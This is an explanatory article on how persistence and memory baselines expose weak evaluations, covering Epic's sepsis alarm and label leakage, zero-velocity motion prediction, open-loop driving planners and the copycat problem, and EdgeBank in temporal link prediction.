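The 0.87 describes a comparison between pairs of patients, although University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains it as correctly identifying a high-risk patient 87% of the time. At the hospital's actual alarm threshold, the tool caught 79% of sepsis cases, often after the patient had met the criteria for sepsis.

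Kamran and colleagues also tested each order separately. Using only scores from before the first blood culture lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, while using only scores from before fluids lowered it to 0.61. The difference fits the leakage explanation, since doctors may order a culture because they strongly suspect sepsis. But the fluids cut-off was a weak test. Fewer than a third of the patients with sepsis received fluids, typically at about the time they met the criteria, so the cut-off removed few scores.

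### How much of the drop is leakage?

An earlier cut-off removes clues left by clinicians, but it also removes ordinary medical information. The median number of laboratory and medication orders was 79 when patients met the criteria and only 22 at the first sepsis-related order. Kamran and colleagues therefore grouped patients by how much data the model had about them. The earlier cut-off gave worse results in every group, although the gap narrowed as data increased.

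They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without current orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09 between the two cut-offs, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. On this rough comparison, more than half of Epic's drop could come from having less and earlier data, and the remaining 0.06 from clinicians' orders. The split is uncertain, partly because nursing scores also contain human judgment.

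The AUC of 0.47 may also be somewhat too low. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, whereas the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. The longer records gave patients without sepsis more chances to reach a high score by accident. In the Berlin data, cutting off the records of patients without sepsis at times matched to sepsis onset raised the AUC for highest scores by 0.08. A correction of that size would lift Epic's model slightly above chance, but not enough to make it a useful early alarm.

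### Whole stays and single moments

Using the highest score from a patient's stay measures whether the model ever raised an alarm in time. But a nurse looking at an alarm needs to know whether the patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours. To measure how well the model predicts this, researchers score every prediction separately and count an alarm as correct only if onset follows within a set horizon.

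*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did both with version 2 of Epic's model, released in 2022. The study covered 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, 1,049 of them with sepsis. Clinicians could not see the scores.

| | One score per stay | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision | 14.5% | 4% |
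| False alarms per correct alarm | 6 | 24 |

For patients with sepsis, the per-stay method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so their earlier false alarms were not counted. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Those stays had a median length of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The bias can therefore go either way, because long stays without sepsis lower the per-stay AUC and short ones raise it.

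The 0.62 also comes from a strict test. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour after admission and then averaged over the hours, so the model could not score higher just because sepsis is most common soon after arrival. Studies that pool the hours report higher figures. Muting a patient's alarms for eight hours after one goes off is a common way to reduce interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, because early false alarms silenced later ones that might have been correct.

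The Berlin study found that the last hours before discharge also affect the score. Patients without sepsis are usually stable by then, so they are easy to tell apart from patients about to fall ill. Its researchers still prefer to include those hours, because an alarm in clinical use has to run during them too.

### The revised model

Version 2 replaced the logistic regression with an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital system can retrain on its own patients. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organizations were using it and more than 100 still used the original. Currey and Tarabichi (2025) reported an AUC of 0.90 for version 2 in one emergency department, compared with 0.77 for the original, as cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026).

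*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, 7,401 of them with sepsis. "Before recognition" in the table means before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before recognition | AUC, each prediction (12 hours) | Median lead over recognition (hours) |
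|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 7.1 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 3.4 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 3.2 |

Version 2's AUC hardly falls when the cut-off moves to the first order, which is strong evidence that the model does more than follow the clinician. It also beat version 1 on the same patients at every site.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.47 from 2024. Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients, while the new study includes emergency patients who soon went home and who are much easier to tell apart from patients with sepsis. This effect can be large. In Dutta and colleagues' data from 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts, version 2 had an AUC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 overall, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

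The lead times can also mislead, because they cover only patients whom the model correctly flagged. A model that raised an alarm for every patient on arrival would therefore have the longest lead. Michigan has the longest lead in the table, but also the lowest AUC and the lowest precision, 13% at a threshold that catches 60% of cases. At every site, the study also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases.

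Clinicians at the four systems could see the alarms, and seeing them might have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that define sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, so the alarms probably prompted few of these. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the alarms from clinicians.

Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before clinical recognition. That holds for Sepsis-3 when the cut-off was before blood cultures or antibiotics, but a cut-off before the first lactate test lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. It also raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of precision across thresholds, from 0.24 to 0.38. Losing information should not improve precision, so the likeliest explanation is that this cut-off also excluded many low-risk patients who never had a lactate test. That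 would have raised the base rate and made the remaining patients harder to tell apart. If so, the drop to 0.75 is weak evidence of leakage, but leakage is still possible because version 2 still has medications and procedures among its inputs.

### Alarms after the first suspicion

An alarm that comes after the first order can still be useful. Ordering a lactate test doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the result promptly or start antibiotics, and the alarm may shorten the delay. An evaluation that counts only alarms before the first order leaves out this benefit.

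A warning before the formal onset of sepsis may still be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of eight real sepsis cases, and on average they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Recognizing sepsis in a prepared case is easier than noticing it on a busy ward, but the result suggests that an alarm two or three hours before the official onset can give an attentive doctor no new information.

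Finding out whether the alarms help requires studies of what happens when staff receive them. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the original model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Dutta and colleagues are skeptical of the 44% figure because it comes from a before-and-after comparison that identified sepsis from billing codes. Greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if nobody received better care.

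Studies disagree on whether the alarms speed up treatment. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which alarms led to earlier antibiotics and shorter hospital stays, while Kamran and colleagues cite another that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. Neither the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues nor the silent trial in Massachusetts measured whether version 2 changes patients' outcomes.

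## Repeating the last pose or the last driving action

Bodies and cars can't change their motion instantly, so repeating the last pose or driving action is a good short-term prediction. In human motion prediction, a model receives a second or two of a person's recorded movement and estimates the poses that follow. Most studies use Human3.6M, a motion-capture dataset in which seven actors perform 15 activities such as walking, eating and talking on the phone.

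In human motion prediction, the persistence baseline repeats the last observed pose and is called the zero-velocity baseline. *On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks* (Martinez, Black and Romero, 2017) compared it with three leading networks of the time, ERD, LSTM-3LR and SRNN. Recent papers on such networks had not included this baseline. Each model received two seconds of motion and predicted the next 400 milliseconds. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual joint angles. The table averages the published results for walking, eating, smoking and discussion.

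| Model | 80 ms | 160 ms | 320 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERD | 1.53 | 1.76 | 2.07 | 2.19 |
| LSTM-3LR | 1.22 | 1.47 | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| SRNN | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| Zero velocity | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| New network by Martinez and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Repeating the last pose beat all three older networks at every horizon. SRNN, the best of them, was 0.80 worse than this baseline at 80 milliseconds and 0.69 worse at 400, so its whole disadvantage arose within the first 80 milliseconds.

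### A jump at the first predicted frame

Martinez and colleagues traced the problem to a visible jump between the last observed pose and the first predicted one. The older networks had to rebuild the entire pose from their internal state, and any mistake appeared in the first prediction. The baseline avoids this jump because it starts from the exact last observed pose.

The training method made the jump worse. A network that trains only on true poses never learns to recover from its own mistakes, so earlier researchers had added increasing amounts of noise to the training data. This helped with long sequences but made the first predicted frames less accurate. When Martinez and colleagues trained a network without noise, its average error was 0.48 at 80 milliseconds but rose to 1.66 at 400 milliseconds.

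To fix this, they fed the network its own predictions during training, as would happen in use. They also added a residual connection, which adds the network's output to the previous pose, so the network only has to predict the change. With the residual connection, the error at 80 milliseconds was 0.36 instead of 1.27. Some of that difference may have another cause, because the network without the connection was trained on one-second predictions and the other on 400-millisecond predictions. Training on all activities together instead of one at a time lowered the error further, to 0.29.

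A residual network that outputs zero repeats the last pose, so this remedy makes copying the default, and the network has to learn when to depart from it. It learned this well for walking, where its error at 400 milliseconds was 0.81, compared with 1.15 for the baseline. For smoking and discussion, which are less regular, it was still slightly worse than repeating the last pose.

### Later models of human motion

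In *Back to MLP*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with 256 test sequences per activity and measured the average distance in millimeters between predicted and actual joint positions.

| Model | 80 ms | 400 ms | 1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero velocity | 23.8 | 88.2 | 136.6 |
| The 2017 residual network | 25.0 | 88.3 | 136.6 |
| A single linear layer | 14.0 | 81.5 | 130.0 |
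| siMLPe | 9.6 | 57.3 | 109.4 |

By this measure, the 2017 network only matches the baseline. Later models are clearly better. siMLPe, a small network by Guo and colleagues, also predicts the change from the last pose, and its error is 60% lower than the baseline's at 80 milliseconds and 20% lower at one second. The single linear layer achieves much of the short-term gain, probably because it can continue each joint's current motion. Over a second, people can change what they are doing, which is harder to predict from their earlier poses.

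The 2017 study used only eight random test sequences per activity. *3D Skeleton-based Human Motion Prediction with Manifold-Aware GAN* (2022) found that this random choice can change the errors significantly, and *Multi-Resolution Haar Network* (2025) calls eight sequences insufficient and uses 256. The zero-velocity baseline shows roughly how large the problem is, because it has nothing to train and should score the same in every paper. In the 2022 study, its average error ranges from 19.6 mm at the shortest horizon to 107.9 mm at the longest, about a fifth lower than Guo and colleagues report. Differences in the test sequences or the choice of joints must explain this gap, which is larger than siMLPe's lead over the closest competing models.

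Mistakes in published tables can also make a baseline look weaker than it is. *Investigating Pose Representations and Motion Contexts Modeling for 3D Motion Prediction* (2021) lists the zero-velocity baseline's error for smoking at 400 milliseconds as 1.11, while Martinez and colleagues reported 0.95. All four of the paper's baseline errors for smoking match its errors for the 2017 network, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. As a result, QuaterNet, a later model with an error of 0.90, appears to beat the baseline by 19%, compared with 5% using the original figure.

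The baseline is now a common reference. *Comparison of Spatio-Temporal Models for Human Motion and Pose Forecasting* (2022) reports that it was the official baseline of DYAD'21, a competition in forecasting people's behavior. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), the final model's error at 80 milliseconds is 22.0 mm, only slightly below the baseline's 23.8 mm. The gap is wider at 400 milliseconds, where the model's error is 69.4 mm and the baseline's is 88.2 mm. The comparison is loose because the model predicts 13 joints and the baseline figure covers 22.

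### Planning a car's path without seeing the road

Developers of self-driving systems often test planners, which choose the car's path, on nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded driving scenes. The planner outputs a path for the next three seconds, and its error is the average distance in meters between that path and the one the human driver took. This is called open-loop evaluation because the planner's output doesn't affect what happens in the recording.

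In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network called AD-MLP for this task without camera or lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Its input was just 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in the last four frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. UniAD and VAD-Base, in the table, plan from camera images.

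| Planner | Error at 1 s (m) | Error at 3 s (m) | Average error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.48 | 1.65 | 1.03 | 0.31% |
| VAD-Base | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.14% |
| AD-MLP | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.19% |
| AD-MLP without the command | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.23% |

AD-MLP's average error was about 20% lower than that of VAD-Base, the best planner with cameras. AD-MLP had fewer collisions than UniAD but more than VAD-Base (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of only two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision test was also crude. It divided the road into half-meter squares and counted about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions, although none had happened.

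The command gave both AD-MLP and VAD-Base a hint about the future, because it was "turn left" if the recorded car ended up more than two meters to the left within the next three seconds. Without the command, AD-MLP's error was 0.35 meters, only 5% below that of VAD-Base with it. AD-MLP still matched VAD-Base, though, despite having no input that showed the road.

AD-MLP does more than copy, since it can continue a turn or a deceleration that has already begun. But if a pedestrian steps out, it can't plan to stop until the recorded car starts slowing down, which happens because the human driver saw the pedestrian. It is therefore a reactive solution, like a sepsis alarm that relies on the doctor's orders. Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy" and blame the evaluation for its good score.

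### How much the cameras contribute

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing the current motion is usually right. A rule that goes straight at the current speed had an average error of 0.83 meters. The planners UniAD and VAD had higher errors, 1.03 and 1.25 meters, when they were not given ego status, which is the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate.

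They then altered the inputs of a VAD model that did use ego status. Blanking every camera image raised its average error only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. Halving the speed reading, with the cameras working normally, raised it to 3.19 meters.

The cameras mattered more for safety than these errors suggest. With blank images, the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% (measured on a finer grid than the earlier rates), and the share of planned paths that hit the edge of the road rose from 2.47% to 3.71%. Small changes in the collision rate are hard to interpret, though, because adding simulated glare to the images lowered it to 0.26%.

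Li and colleagues introduced the curb collision rate to expose planners that ignored the road. It catches the rule of going straight, which hits a curb in 8.62% of cases. But the measure has its own trivial solution, which is to stay still, because a parked car doesn't leave the road. When they set the speed reading to zero, VAD planned to stay almost where it was, and its curb collision rate fell to 1.23%, the lowest in the study.

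The imbalance in the data can also hide improvements. Li and colleagues added map information to a simple planner without ego status. Its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns and rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Only about 13% of the test scenes were turns, so the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%.

### The copycat problem

Many driving models learn by behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. The model trains on recordings of an expert, either a person or another program, and learns to choose the action the expert chose. Some models receive a history of recent images because a single image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. Several groups found that these models predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but drove worse than single-image models.

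Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Their example is an expert who waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A model that repeats the expert's previous action is right at every step except the one where the light changes. When the model drives by itself, the previous action is its own, so it keeps braking and never moves. The model can learn to copy even without a record of past actions, because it can infer them from how the view changes between images.

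*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the more dangerous case of a pedestrian crossing the road. The expert brakes immediately, while the copycat tends to brake late or not at all. The usual validation on recordings kept out of training doesn't reveal the problem, because copying works equally well on them.

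To check for copying, Wen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six simulated robot tasks they tested, the cloned models' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In a hopping task, the prediction error for the clone was about an eighth of the error for the expert. The more predictable the clone was relative to the expert, the worse it tended to perform. This is good evidence of copying, but not proof, since a robot that has fallen over may also act predictably, whatever made it fall.

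A second paper by the group, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, gives a rough condition for when training will prefer the copy. Suppose a share e of the frames are changepoints, where past actions don't predict the expert's next one. If the copycat has a squared error of 1 at changepoints and 0 elsewhere, its average loss is e. Even the best driver the model could become won't match the expert's actions exactly, so it has some average loss E on the recordings. Training favors the copycat whenever

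E > e.

Suppose a recording at ten frames per second shows a car waiting at a light for half a minute, then driving for half a minute. With one changepoint in 600 frames, the copycat's loss is about 0.0017. A competent driver whose pedal position differs from the expert's by 0.1 on average has a loss of at least 0.01, six times the copycat's. Recording at a higher frame rate lowers the copycat's loss further, just as shorter time steps raised the score of copying in music.

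### Giving more weight to moments of change

The 2021 paper's remedy is to make changepoints count for more in training. It works as follows:

1. Train a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. This is a deliberate copycat.
2. For each frame, compute its squared error, called the action prediction error. It is near zero while the expert continues as before and peaks when the expert brakes, turns or drives off.
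3. Give frames with a high error more weight, either by multiplying the weight of the highest-scoring frames by a constant or by using a smooth function of the error.
4. Train the driving model as usual with these weights.

The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 100 routes with dense traffic and many pedestrians. They also tested the models without a speed reading, so the models had to infer their speed from the images. The table shows the share of routes completed.

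| Model | With speed reading | Without speed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Several recent images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Several images, adversarial training | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| Several images, DAgger | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Several images, keyframe weighting | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When the model received a speed reading, adding past images lowered its completion rate by about ten percentage points, and keyframe weighting only recovered that loss. Wen and colleagues suggest that speed was the main information the past images could have added. Without the speed reading, past images helped even a model trained by ordinary behavioral cloning, and keyframe weighting raised the completion rate by another 11 points.

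DAgger, an established method, lets the model drive and collects an expert's actions for the situations the model gets into. Even with 120,000 of these expert labels, it did worse than the weighting, which used only the original recordings.

The results depend on which frames get extra weight. With a speed reading as input, emphasizing rare actions lowered the completion rate to 20.3%, and repeatedly emphasizing the frames where the model did worst lowered it to 3.0%. When changepoints got too much weight, the car sometimes failed to stay in its lane, and Wen and colleagues warn that errors in the recorded actions would look like changepoints. With a speed reading, their model had a slightly higher validation loss than the ordinary clone, so choosing between the two by that loss would have meant picking the worse driver.

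The other remedies are designed to hide the previous action from the model. In the 2020 paper's adversarial method, one network summarizes the recent images, and a second is trained to predict the previous action from the summary. The first is trained to make that prediction fail. But the next action usually resembles the previous one, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information that helps predict the next. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so the first is trained to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't provide.

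Chuang and colleagues separate the latest image from the history. The first part of their model receives the recent images and learns to predict the change in the expert's action. The second combines what the first has learned with the latest image and chooses the action. Predicting the change in action resembles forecasting the hourly change in Dst instead of its level, because in both cases repeating the last value no longer helps. They report better results than earlier remedies achieved in CARLA and in simulated robot tasks.

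### Letting the model drive

All these failures become visible in closed-loop evaluation, where the model's own actions determine what it sees next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests disagree with closed-loop ones because they only cover situations the expert got into, often penalize safe paths that differ from the expert's, and don't let other road users respond. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop tests can't measure whether a model recovers from its mistakes, and recommends treating their scores as auxiliary evidence.

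Mistakes can also accumulate. Suppose a model has a small chance p of a mistake at each of T steps, and one mistake can spoil every later step. The expected number of spoiled steps can approach pT²/2, but an open-loop test would show only pT mistakes on average. At 20 decisions per second, a minute of driving has 1,200 steps. If p is one in 10,000, the open-loop test would show an average of 0.12 mistakes per minute, while the expected number of spoiled steps could be as high as 72.

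Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, uses such a formula to argue that low error on recordings isn't evidence of driving ability. In Kieto's training data, 89% of the short windows show straight driving and only 2% show any braking. Braking ranges from 0 to 1, so a model that never braked would have a mean absolute error of at most 0.02. The released model's error was 0.017, which is almost no evidence of whether it can brake.

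In the simulator, that model drove for hours without a collision, including on routes it had not trained on. It clearly learned to steer, but it was alone on the road, so the drives didn't test whether it would brake for anyone else. Kieto describes these results as observations, not systematic measurements.

Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop results better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners tested in both open and closed loop. For seven planners, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the expert's path and closed-loop driving score, but recalculating the correlation from the paper's table gives −0.14. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1, and with so few planners neither value is distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the lowest error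 of the seven but the second-worst driving score.

The score used by NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, matched the closed-loop ranking much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. It rates a four-second plan on collisions, staying on the road, safe distances, comfort and progress along the route, and doesn't measure the distance from the human's path. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, while the collision check had only 0.45, partly because nearly all the planners had almost perfect marks on it. SafeDrive, the most cautious planner, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalizes driving too slowly.

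Eight planners are too few for a firm conclusion, and newer planners may be better at everything. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Waymo, the self-driving company, which found that open-loop loss predicted closed-loop failures among models with the same architecture but not across architectures. Open-loop loss may therefore be a reasonable guide when developers enlarge a model but a poor one when they compare different designs.

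### Same past, different destination

Even a closed-loop test can favor copying if the right action usually follows from the car's past motion. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, addressed this by changing the destination. They kept the first second of motion from each of 3,888 recorded Waymo scenes and searched the road map for other places the car could have gone, for example by turning left where the human driver went straight. This gave about 9,100 tests in which cars with the same past motion had to take different actions.

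Zhou and colleagues' imitation planner, MTR, reached the destination in 51% of the original scenes and 21% of the new ones. Much of this drop is unsurprising, because the planner followed its most probable path regardless of the destination. When they had it follow whichever of its six candidate paths came closest to the destination, it succeeded in 31% of the new scenes. Some of the remaining difficulty may come from the maneuvers, since turning left across traffic is harder than going straight.

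Combining imitation with reinforcement learning raised completion in the new scenes from 31% to 50%. In reinforcement learning, the planner practices in the simulator and receives rewards for progress and penalties for crashes. Collisions also rose from 16% to 22%, and driving off the road from 9% to 27%, so the results don't support Zhou and colleagues' claim that the combination made the planner safer. The imitation planner got stuck in 45% of the scenes and the combined one in only 1%, so the added training mostly replaced getting stuck with finishing, colliding or driving off the road.

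The simulator also has flaws. Its cars moved differently from the real ones, so when Zhou and colleagues replayed the human drivers' original paths among them, 18% of the drives ended in a collision. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore recommends testing planners both on recordings of real traffic and in a simulator where other road users react.

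## Predicting contacts in a network by remembering past ones

A temporal network is a list of contacts, each with a source, a destination and a time, such as an email between two employees or a flight between two airports. The people or airports are the network's nodes. Temporal link prediction, also called dynamic link prediction, is the task of estimating from past contacts which pairs of nodes will be in contact next. Online shops use such predictions to recommend products, and social networks use them to suggest people to follow. The history a model can copy in this task is the record of which nodes have already been in contact with each other.

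Almost all possible pairs are inactive at any given moment. *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction* (Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studied 13 datasets, one of which covers flights among 13,169 airports over four months. These airports form about 173 million ordered pairs, and on an average day only about 15,800 of them, or one in 11,000, had a flight. A model that always predicted no flight would be right 99.99% of the time.

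Researchers get around this majority baseline by testing on a balanced sample. For each real contact they add a negative, a pair not in contact at that time. They usually keep the source and the time and pick another destination at random. The score is often the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a real contact above a negative. A model that always answers "no contact" then scores only 0.5, but one that remembers past contacts can still score very well.

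### EdgeBank

Poursafaei and colleagues demonstrated this with EdgeBank, a rule that involves no learning. It stores the pairs that have been in contact and predicts a contact for any stored pair. One version keeps every pair, while the other keeps only pairs from a recent window as long as the test period. Both continue to add contacts during the test.

For example, suppose Ann contacts Cara on Monday, nobody on Tuesday, Ben on Wednesday and Finn on Thursday. The training data end on Wednesday, and the window is two days. On Friday, Ann contacts Ben again and Eve for the first time. The unlimited memory then holds Cara, Ben and Finn, while the window holds only Ben and Finn. The AUC depends on who serves as the negative:

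| Negative on Friday | Unlimited memory | Two-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Dan, whom Ann has never contacted | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cara, last contacted on Monday | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Finn, first contacted on Thursday | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Dan is a random negative. Cara is a historical negative, a pair from the training data that is inactive now. Finn is an inductive negative, a pair that appears only in the test period and is inactive now. EdgeBank's predictions for Ben and Eve are the same in every row.

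If a share r of the real contacts and a share f of the negatives are in memory, the average used for yes/no rules in the sepsis section gives

AUC = (1 + r − f) / 2.

In a sparse network, random negatives are rarely in memory, so f is close to zero and the AUC is about (1 + r)/2. With historical negatives, the unlimited memory contains all of them, so f = 1 and the AUC is r/2. Switching from random to historical negatives can therefore lower the AUC by about 0.5, even though the rule still recognizes the same number of real contacts.

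The formula also explains why EdgeBank does poorly on some datasets even with random negatives. In the record of United Nations votes, at least 78% of all ordered pairs of countries voted "yes" together at some point, so a random negative is usually a remembered pair. The unlimited version's AUC is only 0.58 on this dataset, compared with 0.90 on flights.

### Three sets of negatives, three rankings

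Poursafaei and colleagues compared EdgeBank with five neural models on all 13 datasets. The table averages their published AUCs.

| Method | Random negatives | Historical negatives | Inductive negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAWN | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| TGN | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| JODIE | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| EdgeBank, recent window | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| DyRep | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| EdgeBank, unlimited | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
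| TGAT | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

(For TGN on flights with random negatives, the average uses 0.98, which the paper's own table of losses implies, instead of the printed 0.80.)

CAWN, which summarizes random walks backward through past contacts, was clearly the best model with random negatives but dropped to fourth with historical ones, behind the window version of EdgeBank. On LastFM, a record of which songs people played, its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.40, so it usually ranked an old, inactive pair above a real contact. CAWN's performance also correlated most closely with that of the unlimited EdgeBank and fell the most when the negatives changed, which suggests that it relied heavily on memory.

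With historical negatives, the window version matched or beat every neural model on five datasets: flights, UN votes, UN trade, Enron emails and physical contacts among students. It failed on inductive negatives because those pairs were often recent enough to be in its memory. The inductive test was weaker than intended on some datasets. In the phone-proximity data from a student dormitory, 85% of the "inductive" negatives were random pairs because there were so few suitable ones.

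The harder tests also have a trivial solution. If every negative has been in contact before and some real contacts are new, a rule can get an AUC above 0.5 by reversing EdgeBank and predicting a contact only for pairs not in its memory. Reversing any ranking changes its AUC from A to 1 − A. On the online-course data, the window version scored 0.19 with inductive negatives, so its reverse would score 0.81, higher than all five neural models. The reversed rule would still be useless for recommendations. A low score with historical negatives therefore does not necessarily mean that a model is poor, because a model that correctly gives old pairs higher probabilities than new ones loses points whenever a real contact is new.

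### Base3

EdgeBank can't distinguish two pairs that have never been in contact. *Base3* (Kondrup, 2025) adds two signals to it, still without training. The first is PopTrack, from *Temporal graph models fail to capture global temporal dynamics* (2023), which counts how often each destination has appeared, giving recent contacts more weight. The second combines the popularity of the source's recent destinations with a count of past contacts between the pair. Base3 is a weighted sum of the three signals, and the weights depend on whether the pair is in memory and whether the destination is popular.

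The popularity part of Kondrup's formula for the second signal depends only on the source, so for a given source the signal ranks destinations by how often the pair has been in contact before. This is a more detailed form of EdgeBank. Only PopTrack would help choose among new destinations.

Kondrup tested Base3 on five datasets from the Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB), which scores models by mean reciprocal rank. For each prediction, a model scores 1 if it ranks the true destination first among the candidates, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The last column gives the best neural results that Qarkaxhija and Scholtes collected a year later in *Do Temporal Link Predictors Need Learned Memory?* (2026).

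| Dataset | Test pairs not in training data | Base3 | Best of Kondrup's four neural rivals | Best neural result by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 2% | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia edits | 11% | 0.743 | 0.798 | 0.827 |
| Cryptocurrency transfers | 12% | 0.773 | 0.763 | 0.885 |
| Reddit replies | 82% | 0.450 | 0.765 | 0.917 |
| Product reviews | 99% | 0.108 | 0.521 | 0.521 |

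Base3 was competitive where most pairs recur but far behind where most are new. Its small lead on cryptocurrency transfers has since disappeared. Kondrup also tested Base3 on Wikipedia edits with different kinds of negatives. Its AUC was 0.92 with random negatives, 0.78 with historical ones and 0.72 with inductive ones, compared with 0.87, 0.78 and 0.42 for the window version of EdgeBank. Base3's gain in robustness over EdgeBank is almost entirely on inductive negatives.

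Qarkaxhija and Scholtes could reproduce only some of these results. They came within half a point (out of 100) on three datasets but got lower scores on Wikipedia edits and product reviews, and the released code refers to missing files of negative examples. They also found that a memory baseline's score depends on how often it is updated with new contacts. Updating EdgeBank after every contact instead of every 200 raised its best score on Wikipedia edits from 0.571 to 0.644. Infrequent updates can therefore exaggerate a neural model's lead over the baseline.

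### Where neural models gain

An average score doesn't show which contacts a neural model predicts better than memory does. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Where Does Neural Advantage Arise in Continuous-Time Dynamic Graph Prediction?*, looked at this one prediction at a time. They built a model called LiFTER that can use only a few explicit signals from recent contacts:

- whether the pair has been in contact before, how recently, and how far back in the source's history;
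- whether the time since the pair's last contact resembles the gap between its earlier contacts;
- which other contacts the source and the candidate have had lately;
- which destinations tend to follow the source's last one or two.

They tested it against six neural models on the first 32,768 contacts of four datasets. Each cell lists the AUC with random negatives, then with historical negatives.

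| Dataset | EdgeBank | LiFTER | Best neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.93 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 0.92 |
| Reddit | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.97 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.82 |
| Online courses | 0.72 / 0.30 | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.97 / 0.87 |
| LastFM | 0.85 / 0.39 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.67 |

(About half of the "historical" negatives for Wikipedia and Reddit were random, because the source had no suitable earlier destination.)

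LiFTER beats or comes close to the best neural model in every column except LastFM with random negatives. On LastFM with historical negatives, reversing EdgeBank's predictions would give a score of 0.61, higher than four of the six neural models.

Some of LiFTER's success comes from information other than recurrence. On the online-course data, its AUC falls from 0.87 to 0.59 without the signals about which destination tends to come next, probably because students work through the material in order. Those signals also use learned vectors for each destination, so LiFTER is partly a neural model. Its results show that a few kinds of information are enough, but they don't show that simple counting is enough.

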